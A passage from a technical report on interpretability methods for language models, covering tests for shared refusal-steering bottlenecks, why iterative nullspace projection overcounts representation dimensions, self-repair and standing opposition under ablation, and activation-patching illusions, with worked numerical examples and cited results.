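The average changes at the end of the network were more alike, with pairwise cosines of at least 0.75 for every steering layer except the last. The last layer's vector caused a change with a cosine of only about 0.21 with the rest. It works differently because it mainly promotes a particular opening word. Sinii and colleagues conclude that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms. For the other layers, the measurements are also consistent with routes that start differently and then converge, but agreement so close to the output is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

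*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) also uses differences between layers, as evidence that two sets of features in Gemma 2 9B belong to separate circuits rather than feed a shared later step. One set is associated with refusals on safety grounds, and the other with deflecting replies in which the model talks about itself. Ablating the deflection features has an effect from layer 9 onwards, while ablating the safety features has one only from layer 20. But the same pattern would appear if the model computed the two signals at different depths and they met afterwards. Ablating either set still has an effect at layer 31, which suggests that any shared step comes later in the model's 42 layers.

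### A test for a downstream bottleneck

These studies suggest a four-step test, with each step more demanding than the last. Researchers can run the whole test on harmless requests, using vectors that make a model refuse them.

1. **Compare the later changes.** Measure how similar the vectors' effects on the activations are at each later layer, with random vectors as the baseline. A rise in similarity well before the output suggests where the routes might meet.
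2. **Trace the circuits.** Find the connections that carry each vector's effect and measure their overlap. Compare it with the overlap for vectors that produce an unrelated behaviour.
3. **Exchange the circuits.** Let each vector act only through the circuit found for another. If it fails, the vectors use different connections, however similar their effects.
4. **Block the suspected shared step.** Choose a direction w of length one at a layer where the changes have become similar, and hold the amount along it at its unsteered value.

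The last step uses two runs on the same text. If h₀ is the unsteered activation and hₛ the steered one, the replacement is

h′ = hₛ + (w·h₀ − w·hₛ)w

The component along w then has its unsteered value, while the rest of the activation stays as steered. If all the vectors act through w, the model should stop refusing harmless requests. Later layers may rebuild the signal, so the test is worth repeating with the replacement made at every later layer too.

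Blocking is necessary because the earlier steps cannot show that the vectors share a quantity. A circuit of hundreds of connections can carry many signals at once, so two vectors could send different signals through it. The main experiments of Wollschläger and colleagues, Joad and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues do not include blocking.

Researchers should compute w from some of the vectors and test it on others, because a direction fitted to every vector may cancel their effects without being a natural step in the computation. They should also block a control direction along which steering causes an equally large change. If blocking one direction is not enough, they can block several, but each added direction weakens the claim, because the whole residual stream is trivially a bottleneck.

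| Result of blocking w | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Refusals stop for all vectors, but not with the control direction | The vectors share a bottleneck at w |
| Refusals stop for some vectors only | The other vectors have a route around w |
| Refusals continue for all vectors | The amount along w changes with refusal but does not cause it, or other routes can replace it |
| Refusals stop only after blocking many directions | The routes may be separate, or the shared quantity may not be linear |

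Even if w is a bottleneck for steering, it might play no part in ordinary refusals. Researchers can test this without steering vectors by taking two similar requests, one that the model normally answers and one that it refuses, and swapping the amount along w between them. If swapping these naturally occurring values changes whether the model refuses, the model uses w in ordinary operation.

The eleven directions found by Joad and colleagues would suit the full test well. If they all act through a shared quantity that controls only whether the model refuses, blocking that quantity should return the refusal rate on harmless requests to normal for all eleven. The answers might still show traces of each direction's style, such as remarks about being an AI or requests for more information.

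## Probes: why many orthogonal classifiers can read one difference

Researchers can also find many dissimilar solutions without changing the network's behaviour. Several orthogonal probes may predict the same property from the same activations. A difference along a single axis can support many such probes, so their number need not equal the number of dimensions in which the network represents the property, although some researchers treat the two as equal.

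### Iterative nullspace projection

The usual way to find such probes is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out* to remove information such as gender from word vectors. For a property with two values, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Ablate the classifier's direction in every vector.
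3. Train a new classifier on the resulting vectors.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common value.

Each new classifier is orthogonal to the earlier ones, because the vectors no longer vary along the removed directions. In a test on 300-dimensional word vectors, a linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the gender subspace is "spanned by dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

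In this experiment, one direction determined all the labels, because Ravfogel and colleagues chose the words by their projection on the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". Each later classifier could not use any direction that the earlier ones had used, so it found another that correlates with this one. Some of these directions may reflect separate cues to gender, but the number of rounds doesn't show how many do.

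Other studies reason similarly. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) reports that a second truth probe, orthogonal to the first, still performed better than chance, and infers that truth occupies a subspace rather than a single direction. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar procedure to video models. It reports about 20 directions for whether a scene is physically possible and 40 to 50 for the direction in which an object moves, rising to 80 near the output. It cites these counts as evidence of a distributed, high-dimensional representation.

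### A difference along one axis

A two-dimensional example shows why the count can exceed the number of axes along which the classes differ. Let δ be the difference between the mean activations of two equally common classes, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within each class. If both classes have normal distributions with the same Σ, the most accurate linear probe is

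w = Σ⁻¹δ

The accuracy of a probe along any direction p depends on the distance between the class means along p, measured in standard deviations:

s = p·δ / √(pᵀΣp), accuracy = Φ(s/2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Now suppose that

δ = (2, 0) and Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

The classes differ only in the first coordinate. Both coordinates have a variance of 1, and their correlation within each class is 0.8.

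A probe that uses only the first coordinate has s = 2 and an accuracy of 84%. The best probe points along (1, −0.8). The second coordinate doesn't help predict the class by itself, but it tends to rise and fall with the first, so subtracting 0.8 of it cancels much of the noise. The standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6, which raises s to 3.33 and the accuracy to about 95%.

INLP then removes this probe's direction, which leaves only the orthogonal direction (0.8, 1). Because w and δ are not parallel, part of δ remains along this direction, with length 1.25 instead of the original 2. The standard deviation there is 1.33, so a second probe, orthogonal to the first, has s = 0.94 and an accuracy of about 68%, even though the difference lies along one axis.

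If the researcher removes δ instead, only the second coordinate remains. Its distribution is the same in both classes, so no probe can do better than chance.

| Step | Direction read | Accuracy of best linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | (1, −0.8) | 95% |
| First probe removed | (0.8, 1) | 68% |
| Mean difference removed instead | None useful | 50% |

The same thing can happen repeatedly in a large network. Each round removes the direction of the best probe, but some of the difference δ is left over unless that direction is parallel to what remained of δ before the round.

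They are parallel if the noise is equal in every direction. INLP then stops after one round, but many orthogonal probes can still work. If the standard deviation is 1 in every direction and δ has a length of 10, δ can have a component of about 1.05 along each of 90 orthogonal directions, which is enough for 70% accuracy. This is the counterpart of the bound on orthogonal steering vectors. The number of orthogonal probes that work, the number of rounds INLP takes and the number of axes along which the classes differ are therefore three different quantities.

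### Equal means and linear guardedness

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves a general result behind the example. The paper calls a label linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. A loss is convex if the loss of an average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. The theorem is that a label is linearly guarded if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

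If the class means are equal, no linear predictor can beat the best constant prediction. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. Because the loss is convex, replacing every output with its class average cannot raise the expected loss, and when the means are equal, this replacement gives the same prediction for every input. Conversely, if the means differ, some linear predictor achieves a lower cross-entropy loss (the loss used in logistic regression) than the best constant prediction.

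A label with two values has only one difference in means, so removing one direction is always enough to guard it against linear classifiers. Success with one removal is therefore not evidence that the representation is one-dimensional. This problem arose in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023). A commenter on that post generated artificial data in which two independent coordinates each predicted the label. Removing the mean difference left no linear classifier with decent accuracy, even though the label had affected both coordinates.

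The method that Belrose and colleagues derive, also called LEACE, removes the difference in means while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For two classes it reduces to

h′ = h − [w·(h − m) / (w·δ)] δ

where m is the overall mean. The probe w measures how much to remove, and δ gives the direction in which to remove it. In the example, mean projection sets the first coordinate to zero, whereas LEACE keeps the part of it that the second coordinate predicts.

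Roger's experiments show the same contrast in a language model. He studied a method that trains classifiers, or probes, to separate true answers from false ones without using labels. In the question-answering model UnifiedQA, he trained 20 of these probes in succession, each orthogonal to the earlier ones. Removing the first probe's direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%, and accuracy fell only slightly over all 20. Removing the difference in means lowered accuracy to about 50%, both for this method and for probes trained with labels.

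Probes with random directions also scored well above 50%, partly because researchers can swap all of a probe's answers when scoring it. A random probe is therefore a better baseline than 50% for judging whether the twentieth probe found anything specific.

### One projection against 35 rounds

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, repeated the word-vector experiments with mean projection, which removes the difference in means. One projection reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy to 50.6%. INLP needed 14 rounds to reach about the same level.

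The extra rounds had side effects. For 40 randomly chosen words, Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared the three nearest neighbours before and after removal. Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, while 35 rounds of INLP changed 43. INLP also raised the correlation between the vectors and human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of this improvement came from reducing the number of dimensions, whether or not they concerned gender, since one mean projection followed by 34 random projections gave an average correlation of 0.478, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.50.

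This matters for studies that remove information from a network to find out what it relies on. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) removed grammatical information from BERT, an earlier language model, and measured how well it still predicted words. Its accuracy before any removal was 94.1%. For each removal method, they also tested removing as many random directions as the method had removed.

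| Information removed | INLP | Random control for INLP | Mean projection | Random control for mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

In the first two rows, INLP did less damage than its random control, so we cannot attribute the drop to the loss of grammatical information. Mean projection did more damage than its control in all three rows. For grammatical relations, INLP used 779 projections and mean projection used 41, one per category. The base version of BERT has 768 dimensions, so if Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used that version, the 779 directions cannot all be independent.

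The method used to remove a property can also change where that property seems to matter. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time. The effect was greatest at layer 6 with INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, and at layer 11 with LEACE, which removed 17.

### How the count changes with the coordinates

In the two-dimensional example, changing coordinates can change the INLP count without changing the information. Replacing the first coordinate x₁ with x₁ − 0.8x₂ leaves δ at (2, 0) but makes the coordinates uncorrelated within each class. The best probe still has 95% accuracy but now points along δ, so INLP stops after one round instead of two.

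*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It also gives an eight-dimensional example in which a target that depends on two directions has an erasure count of two in one set of coordinates and eight in others.

They mainly question the inference that Joseph and colleagues draw from video models. To test it, they simulated data with four dimensions, two of which determined an angle. They repeatedly trained probes to predict the angle's sine and cosine, removing two directions each round. With 4,000 examples, all 20 runs stopped after one round. After a change of coordinates that mixed in the other two dimensions, the runs averaged 5.75 rounds, with a limit of eight. That average would mean removing more than eleven directions from a four-dimensional space, so the later rounds cannot all have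 removed something new.

The simulation shows that counts like those for the video models cannot establish a high-dimensional representation, although it does not show that the counts themselves are wrong. Joseph and colleagues also have evidence from steering. Adding a vector along one probe left an average error of more than 80 degrees from the intended direction of motion, while steering along all the probes at one layer reduced it to less than 0.5 degrees. This is better evidence than the count because it tests what happens when the activations change. However, the experiment measured the direction that a decoder read from the model, so it shows what the decoder depends on, which may not be what the model uses.

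Jin and colleagues recommend reporting INLP counts together with the type of probe, its regularisation (the penalty on large weights), the coordinates and the stopping rule. They also distinguish the count from two quantities that do not depend on the coordinates. One is the smallest number of directions that contain all the information about a label. The other is the smallest number whose removal makes the label unpredictable. Both are one in the two-dimensional example.

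### What equal means leave in the activations

The theorem concerns expected loss, not accuracy. Suppose 90% of one class has the value 1 and the rest has −9, while 90% of the other class has −1 and the rest has 9. Both means are zero, yet a classifier that uses only the value's sign is right 90% of the time. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose replacing the mean with a kind of median to handle such outliers, but that median is slow to compute in many dimensions.

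Non-linear information can survive too. In the word-vector experiments, a small neural network could still identify gender with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP and 81.6% after one mean projection. The later layers of a language model are also non-linear, so they could in principle use information that no linear probe can read.

The choice of test data can raise or lower the measured accuracy. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (Johansson, 2024) shows that accuracy can fall below chance when the same examples are used to compute the projection and to test for remaining label information. Mean projection makes the two class means equal. Leaving out one example then moves its class mean away from it, so a classifier that chooses the nearer mean tends to get that example wrong. Below-chance accuracy is therefore evidence that a trace of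 the label remains, not that removal was thorough.

With new examples, error in the estimated mean difference has the opposite effect. Jin and colleagues simulated vectors with 1,024 dimensions, only one of which determined the label. They scored a new classifier by how often it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one (chance is 0.5). After one mean projection, the score was 0.881 when they estimated the means from 100 examples and 0.572 when they used 8,000. A probe may therefore still work after mean projection because the mean difference was poorly estimated, rather than because a second dimension carries the label.

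Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. The best direction for reading a property can differ from the direction in which the property changes the activations, as w and δ do in the example. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that these two directions can be almost orthogonal.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a probe on a version of Gemma 9B perfectly distinguished the two values of a fact given in the prompt, but steering along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. This is weak evidence that the model ignores the fact, because the experiment added the same vector whichever value was correct. It does show that a direction that works very well for reading a fact can be nearly useless for steering.

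### What would show several dimensions

A single label with two values provides little evidence about the number of dimensions, because it has only one difference in means. Several labels that vary independently can provide more. For example, a researcher could choose cities in the north-east, north-west, south-east and south-west, and compute one mean difference between north and south and another between east and west. If the two differences are not parallel, the class means vary in two dimensions. Unlike the INLP count, this number is the same in any linear coordinates. All four combinations are necessary because a probe for one label could succeed by reading the other if most northern cities were also eastern.

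The comparison should use the mean differences, not the probes. With Σ from the earlier example, mean differences of (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) have a cosine of 0.98, but their best probes point along the orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1).

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) presents nearly orthogonal probes for six labels, with cosines of at most 0.25 in absolute value, as confirmation of a multi-dimensional subspace. However, a single direction accounted for 68% to 97% of the variance in the mean differences, which the paper attributes to a shared signal that the prompt had been modified. The remaining variance may contain further dimensions, but the angles between the probes do not establish that it does.

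Several dimensions in the activations also need not mean several independent quantities, as the earlier example of weekdays arranged around a circle shows.

Separate causal effects, like those of latitude and longitude in the earlier example, would be stronger evidence. The researcher has to measure them in the model's answers, since orthogonal directions can still affect each other in later layers.

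Steering along several probes can work better than steering along one even if they all read the same difference. *Truth Forest* (2023) reports that a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 37.2% with one direction to 41.1% with three, then fell to 37.5% with six. Over the same range, the divergence from the model's normal output rose from 0.12 to 0.44, so the intervention also became stronger as directions were added. If each probe contains part of the same mean difference, adding several of them moves the activations further along it. A fairer comparison would test the probes against the mean difference alone, steered at a strength that produces the same divergence.

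## Ablations: redundancy, backup parts and standing opposition

Ablation is the usual test of whether a network needs a particular part. But removing a part may change little because other parts make up for the loss. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that the part is unimportant, and small effects from removing many parts one at a time don't prove that the behaviour is spread across them.

### How other parts hide a loss

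Suppose removing attention head A lowers the correct answer's logit by much less than A appears to contribute. Another head, B, may be a parallel copy that produces the same signal with or without A, and the later layers may need only one of the two. Or B may be a dormant backup, which contributes nothing on normal inputs and starts to produce the signal when A's output is missing.

In standing opposition, by contrast, one part cancels some of another's effect while the network is intact. Suppose that A adds 2 to the logit and B responds to A's output by subtracting 1.4. Removing A also removes B's response, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.

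Parallel copies and dormant backups are both forms of redundancy, since B can produce the signal without A. Under standing opposition, B has no copy of the signal. Opposition can explain why ablating A weakens the behaviour less than expected, but if most of the behaviour survives, some other part must be producing it.

### Name-mover heads and their backups

The best-known case comes from the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". Wang and colleagues found three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer). These heads attend to a name earlier in the sentence and raise its logit. Replacing the outputs of all three with averages lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

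Wang and colleagues then remeasured each remaining head's direct effect on the logits. They labelled eight of the most influential heads backup name-mover heads, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two attended more to the repeated name. Some heads that became important after the removal had already helped slightly before it, so "dormant" may be too strong a word for them.

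Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, normally lower the logit of the correct name. After the removal they lowered it less, and 10.7 began to raise it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) report in *Copy Suppression* that, on ordinary text, when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, 10.7 attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. An ablation that kept only this mechanism preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output. In the name task, the correct name has already appeared, so the head lowers its logit too. Without the name movers, the prediction of that name is weaker, so the head suppresses it less.

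McDougall and colleagues also measured how much of the compensation the two suppressing heads explain. They compared each later component's contribution to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers. The suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total change. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which work by a different mechanism, so this single ablation experiment involved both backups and standing opposition.

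*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a somewhat larger loss for the same three heads, 0.28 out of a logit difference of 2.57, or 11%. It also describes a method for finding backups, which ablates each remaining head twice, once with the name movers working and once without them, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows without the name movers. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model. This comparison favours the method, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by their influence after removing the name movers.

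A more convincing experiment in the same paper removed the name movers while holding the selected heads at their normal outputs. The preference for the correct name fell sharply, so the change in those heads had caused part of the recovery.

### Self-repair in larger models

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for it in a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. They compared how much each ablation lowered the logit of the model's top answer with the layer's direct effect, which is how much its output raises that logit without passing through later components. For most layers, the logit fell by less than the direct effect, although one might expect it to fall by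 at least that much, since later components may also depend on the layer.

Other layers compensated in two ways. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the top answer also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

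Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units. Google DeepMind trained its model without dropout and still found self-repair, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, although it may still contribute in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues use a simple model to show why an ablation without effect is ambiguous. Let the output be

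y = x + f

where x normally equals some value u. If f = −x, the later part always cancels x, and the output is 0 whatever happens to x. If f is 0 when x = u, and u when a researcher sets x to 0, the later part replaces what is missing and the output stays at u. Setting x to 0 leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but only in the second does the signal ever reach it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They define

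self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the correct answer's logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct answer's logit rose after the ablation.

Some of this compensation comes from rescaling the residual stream and involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a multiple of its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the division amplifies everything that remains. If the logit is 15 and the ablation shortens the stream by about 2%, the remaining logit grows by about 0.3, which would account for all of the self-repair in the example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes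 up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

They also found standing opposition in small sets of neurons. In one experiment on Llama 7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. In one smaller model where they checked, the neurons that compensated most varied between prompts, so a list of compensating parts from one set of prompts may not apply to another.

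### Redundancy and degeneracy in biology

Rushing and Nanda also observed GPT-2 small's backup heads copying names on more general text with nothing ablated. They suggest that several heads can copy names, and that a later one does so when no earlier one has. If so, the backups are more like different parts with overlapping functions than spare copies.

Biologists distinguish redundancy in the strict sense, where identical parts perform the same function, from degeneracy, where structurally different parts do. *A probabilistic and context-dependent cell culture modelling framework for regulatory toxicology* credits Edelman and Gally (2001) with introducing the term "degeneracy" in this sense. An example is that cells can produce the energy-carrying molecule ATP by two different chemical routes. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* compares redundancy to a boat with two engines and degeneracy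 to one with sails and oars. The biological term is unrelated to the degenerate solutions discussed earlier.

Ablating parts on only one kind of prompt can make degenerate parts look like copies, because degenerate parts, according to *Networked buffering*, behave alike only under some conditions. Two heads that can replace each other on sentences about Mary and John might fail to do so on other text. Repeating a joint ablation on several kinds of prompt can reveal this.

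### Ablation as a dose

Testing a network with and without a part gives only two data points, which cannot show whether a later part switches on suddenly or responds in proportion throughout. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps, using the dose scale introduced earlier.

The models had to answer "True" or "False", and the two statements in each pair differed only in the fact asserted. Let a be a neuron's activation on the current statement and a′ its activation on the opposite one. If m is the midpoint between them and Δ = a′ − a, setting the activation to v gives a dose of

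λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m = 4 and Δ = −4. On the true statement, leaving the neuron at 6 gives a dose of +1, setting it to 4 gives 0, setting it to 2 gives −1, and setting it to 0 gives −2. Zero ablation does more here than remove the neuron's signal, because it pushes the activation past its value on the false statement.

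In each of four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, Ahmad and colleagues identified one or two core neurons that support the correct verdict. Giving these neurons a dose of −1 removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct answer. The researchers then varied the dose and measured the contribution E of other directions in the later layers. E is how far the preference for the correct answer fell when they replaced a direction's value with its value on the opposite statement, at the matching dose. A negative E means the direction was working against that answer.

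The nearly linear responses between doses of −1 and +1 fit the equation

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution when the core's signal is neutral, and γ is the slope. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. Of the 68 directions with slopes reliably different from zero, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

One neuron in Mistral's last layer acts as a counterweight. Its own term is about −0.39 and its slope about −0.40, so the line predicts contributions of −0.79 at the normal dose, −0.39 at the neutral dose and almost 0 at −1. The measured values were about −0.76 at the normal dose and 0.04 at −1. An experiment with only these two doses would show the neuron's contribution rising by 0.8 after damage to the core. The rise occurs because the neuron stops opposing the answer, and its final contribution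 is almost nothing.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is the release of a response already present in the intact network. They fitted straight lines to the responses at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested the lines by predicting the results at +0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements gave better predictions, so the responses are not exactly straight. But they are smooth, which counts against a sudden switch in these directions.

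Slopes also tended to be steeper when the model's weights connected the direction more closely to the core, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This suggests that the slopes reflect connections learned in training. But the same measure of the weights predicted the directions' normal contributions about as well, so it is not specific to slopes.

### How much standing opposition explains

A part with a negative slope doesn't always oppose the correct answer. One attention direction in Mistral has an own term of about +0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it supports the correct answer by about 0.22 normally and by 0.38 when the core's signal is reversed. Because it already helps before the damage and helps more after it, this part is closer to redundancy than to opposition. The law shows that the response was present beforehand, but only the sign of a part's contribution at the normal dose shows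 whether it was opposing the answer.

The effects can also be very small. In Llama, when the core went from +1 to −1, the strongest counterweight's contribution rose by about 0.14 over the true and false statements together, while the model's preference for the correct answers fell by 4.1.

The study covers one narrow task and measures the answer at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because the weights linked them to words such as "true", "false" and "wrong". The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is therefore little evidence about the network as a whole. Most of the lines also fail for doses beyond −1. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out dormant backups, which have almost no effect normally and become active only after damage. Such backups may be among the parts that were not linked to these kinds of words.

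Ahmad and colleagues address some of these concerns with a test on GPT-2 small. They swapped the two names in each sentence and varied the dose to name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten later heads in the published circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' account that 10.7 suppresses what earlier parts predict.

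The evidence about the backup heads is weaker. Of the eight that Wang and colleagues listed, two are in the same layer as heads 9.6 and 9.9, so changing 9.6 or 9.9 cannot affect them. Two more had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The other four had negative slopes, between −0.02 and −0.13.

The experiment also left the third name mover, 10.0, working. The doses moved the heads' outputs from one name towards the other, so the names were never removed, and a backup that responds to a missing name might have stayed inactive throughout. Standing opposition explains head 10.7 well, but some of the backup heads may still be dormant in the sense that *Conditional Co-Ablation* proposes. That paper's method cannot settle the question either, because it compares only two states, and a head's effect would also grow between them if the head responded gradually.

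### Comparing ablations at different places

Ablations of two non-overlapping parts can have similar effects even if the parts don't matter equally, because the ablations may differ in dose as well as place. Suppose that neuron A has activations of 6 and 2 on a pair of statements, as before, while neuron B has activations of 3 and −3. On the first statement, setting A to zero changes its dose from 1 to −2, while setting B to zero changes its dose from 1 to 0. If each unit of dose changes the logit difference by 1 for A and by 3 for B, both ablations lower it by 3, even though B matters three times as much as A at equal doses.

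Mean ablation doesn't fully solve this problem. If the reference set contains equal numbers of the two kinds of statement, the average dose is about 0, but the dose can be large for a pair whose two activations are close together. Mean ablation was also a different intervention on two heads with the same function, the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small. The median dose was near 0 for both, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of pairs in 9.6 and only 8% in 9.9.

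Replacing an activation with its value on a randomly chosen input can also produce a misleading average. In a balanced set of true and false statements, about half the replacements come from statements with the same truth value and change little, while the other half nearly reverse the signal. The average can resemble a moderate ablation even though few individual replacements have a moderate effect.

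A dose also describes the ablation of a head less completely than the ablation of a neuron, because a neuron's activation is one number while a head's output is a vector. Ablating a head may change properties unrelated to the contrast between two names, and later parts may respond to those changes too. Two head ablations with the same dose can therefore still differ in other ways.

Weak effects from many separate ablations do not by themselves show that a representation is distributed. Suppose removing any one of ten heads reduces a behaviour by only 2%. Each head might carry a small part of the behaviour, the heads might be parallel copies, or removing each one might also weaken a part that opposes the behaviour. The sizes of the ten losses cannot distinguish these cases.

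### Measuring the other parts

A better test varies the strength of the intervention on the suspected part, A, and measures another part, B, before and after each change. The interventions should include several steps between A's normal value and its opposite. The researcher should then remove A and B separately and together, and also remove A while holding B at its normal output, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* did with the backup heads.

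| Measurement | Parallel copy | Dormant backup | Standing opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's contribution on normal inputs | Positive | Near zero | Negative |
| B's contribution as A's signal falls | Stays the same | Stays near zero, then rises | Rises steadily towards zero |
| Removing B alone | Little effect | Little effect | Strengthens the behaviour |
| Removing A with B held at its normal output | Same loss as removing A alone | Larger loss | Larger loss |
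| Removing A and B together | Much larger loss than removing A alone | Larger loss than removing A alone | About the same loss as removing A alone |

The interaction contrast alone is not enough to tell redundancy from opposition, because it can be negative under both. In the opening example of opposition, removing B raises the pair's contribution to the logit from 0.6 to 2, and this rise identifies the opposition.

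The measure of B's contribution should include its effects through later components. B's direct effect on the logits is easy to compute, but this measure misses parts that act through others, which may be one reason early studies found compensation mainly in late layers. The researcher should also repeat the ablations with the residual stream's scaling factor fixed at its normal value, to see how much of the compensation is just rescaling. Smaller changes to A may reduce the amount of rescaling. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for full ablations.

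If A is one of several parts that carry the signal, changing it alone may give an inaccurate picture of B. Three of the models Ahmad and colleagues studied had two core neurons each. In Mistral, reversing both neurons changed the opposing directions by more than the sum of the separate effects. In Gemma, reversing both produced an average change of 0.43, slightly less than the sum of the separate changes, 0.34 and 0.13.

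Other parts can also hide B's response. In GPT-2 small, head 11.10 at first seemed not to follow the law, because its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it was responding to the name movers mainly through head 10.7. When they changed 10.7 together with the name movers, 11.10's response became nearly linear, and its slope went from −0.07 to −0.27.

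## Activation patching: when a patch opens a route the network does not use

While ablation can make an important part look unimportant, activation patching can make a part look as if it carries the signal when it has no role in the network's ordinary operation. This can happen when researchers patch one direction within a component instead of the whole component.

Patching along a direction v of length one changes only the amount along v, as in the blocking test for refusal vectors. If h is the activation on the current input and h′ the activation on another input, the result is

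h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a patch can succeed perfectly along a direction the network does not rely on. They call this an interpretability illusion, which in this report's terms is a degenerate solution.

### A network with two perfect patches

Their example is a network that takes in a number x and has three hidden units:

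h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The network always outputs x, which reaches the output through h₃. The unit h₁ also holds a copy of x, but it has no connection to the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The unit h₂ is connected to the output but is 0 on every input, so they call it dormant.

Suppose the current input is 1 and the other input is 5. Patching h₃ changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. We can instead patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which is orthogonal to h₃. The component along v is 1/√2 on the current input and 5/√2 on the other, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

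The second patch works because v combines a unit that has the information with a unit that can affect the output. The difference between the inputs appears in h₁, and the patch writes half of it into h₂. Makelov and colleagues prove that half is the most a mixture of two such directions can transfer, and that an equal mixture achieves it. The weight of 2 on h₂ then doubles this half to the full difference.

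### Which tests tell the two patches apart

| Intervention | Hidden units when x = 1 and x′ = 5 | Output | Output in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | x |
| Patch h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | x′ |
| Patch along v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | x′ |
| Patch h₁ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | x |
| Patch h₂ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | x |
| Patch h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | x |
| Patch h₃ and along v | (3, 2, 5) | 9 | 2x′ − x |
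| Patch along v, holding h₂ at 0 | (3, 0, 1) | 1 | x |
| Ablate h₃ | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate v | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate h₁ and h₂ | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | x |

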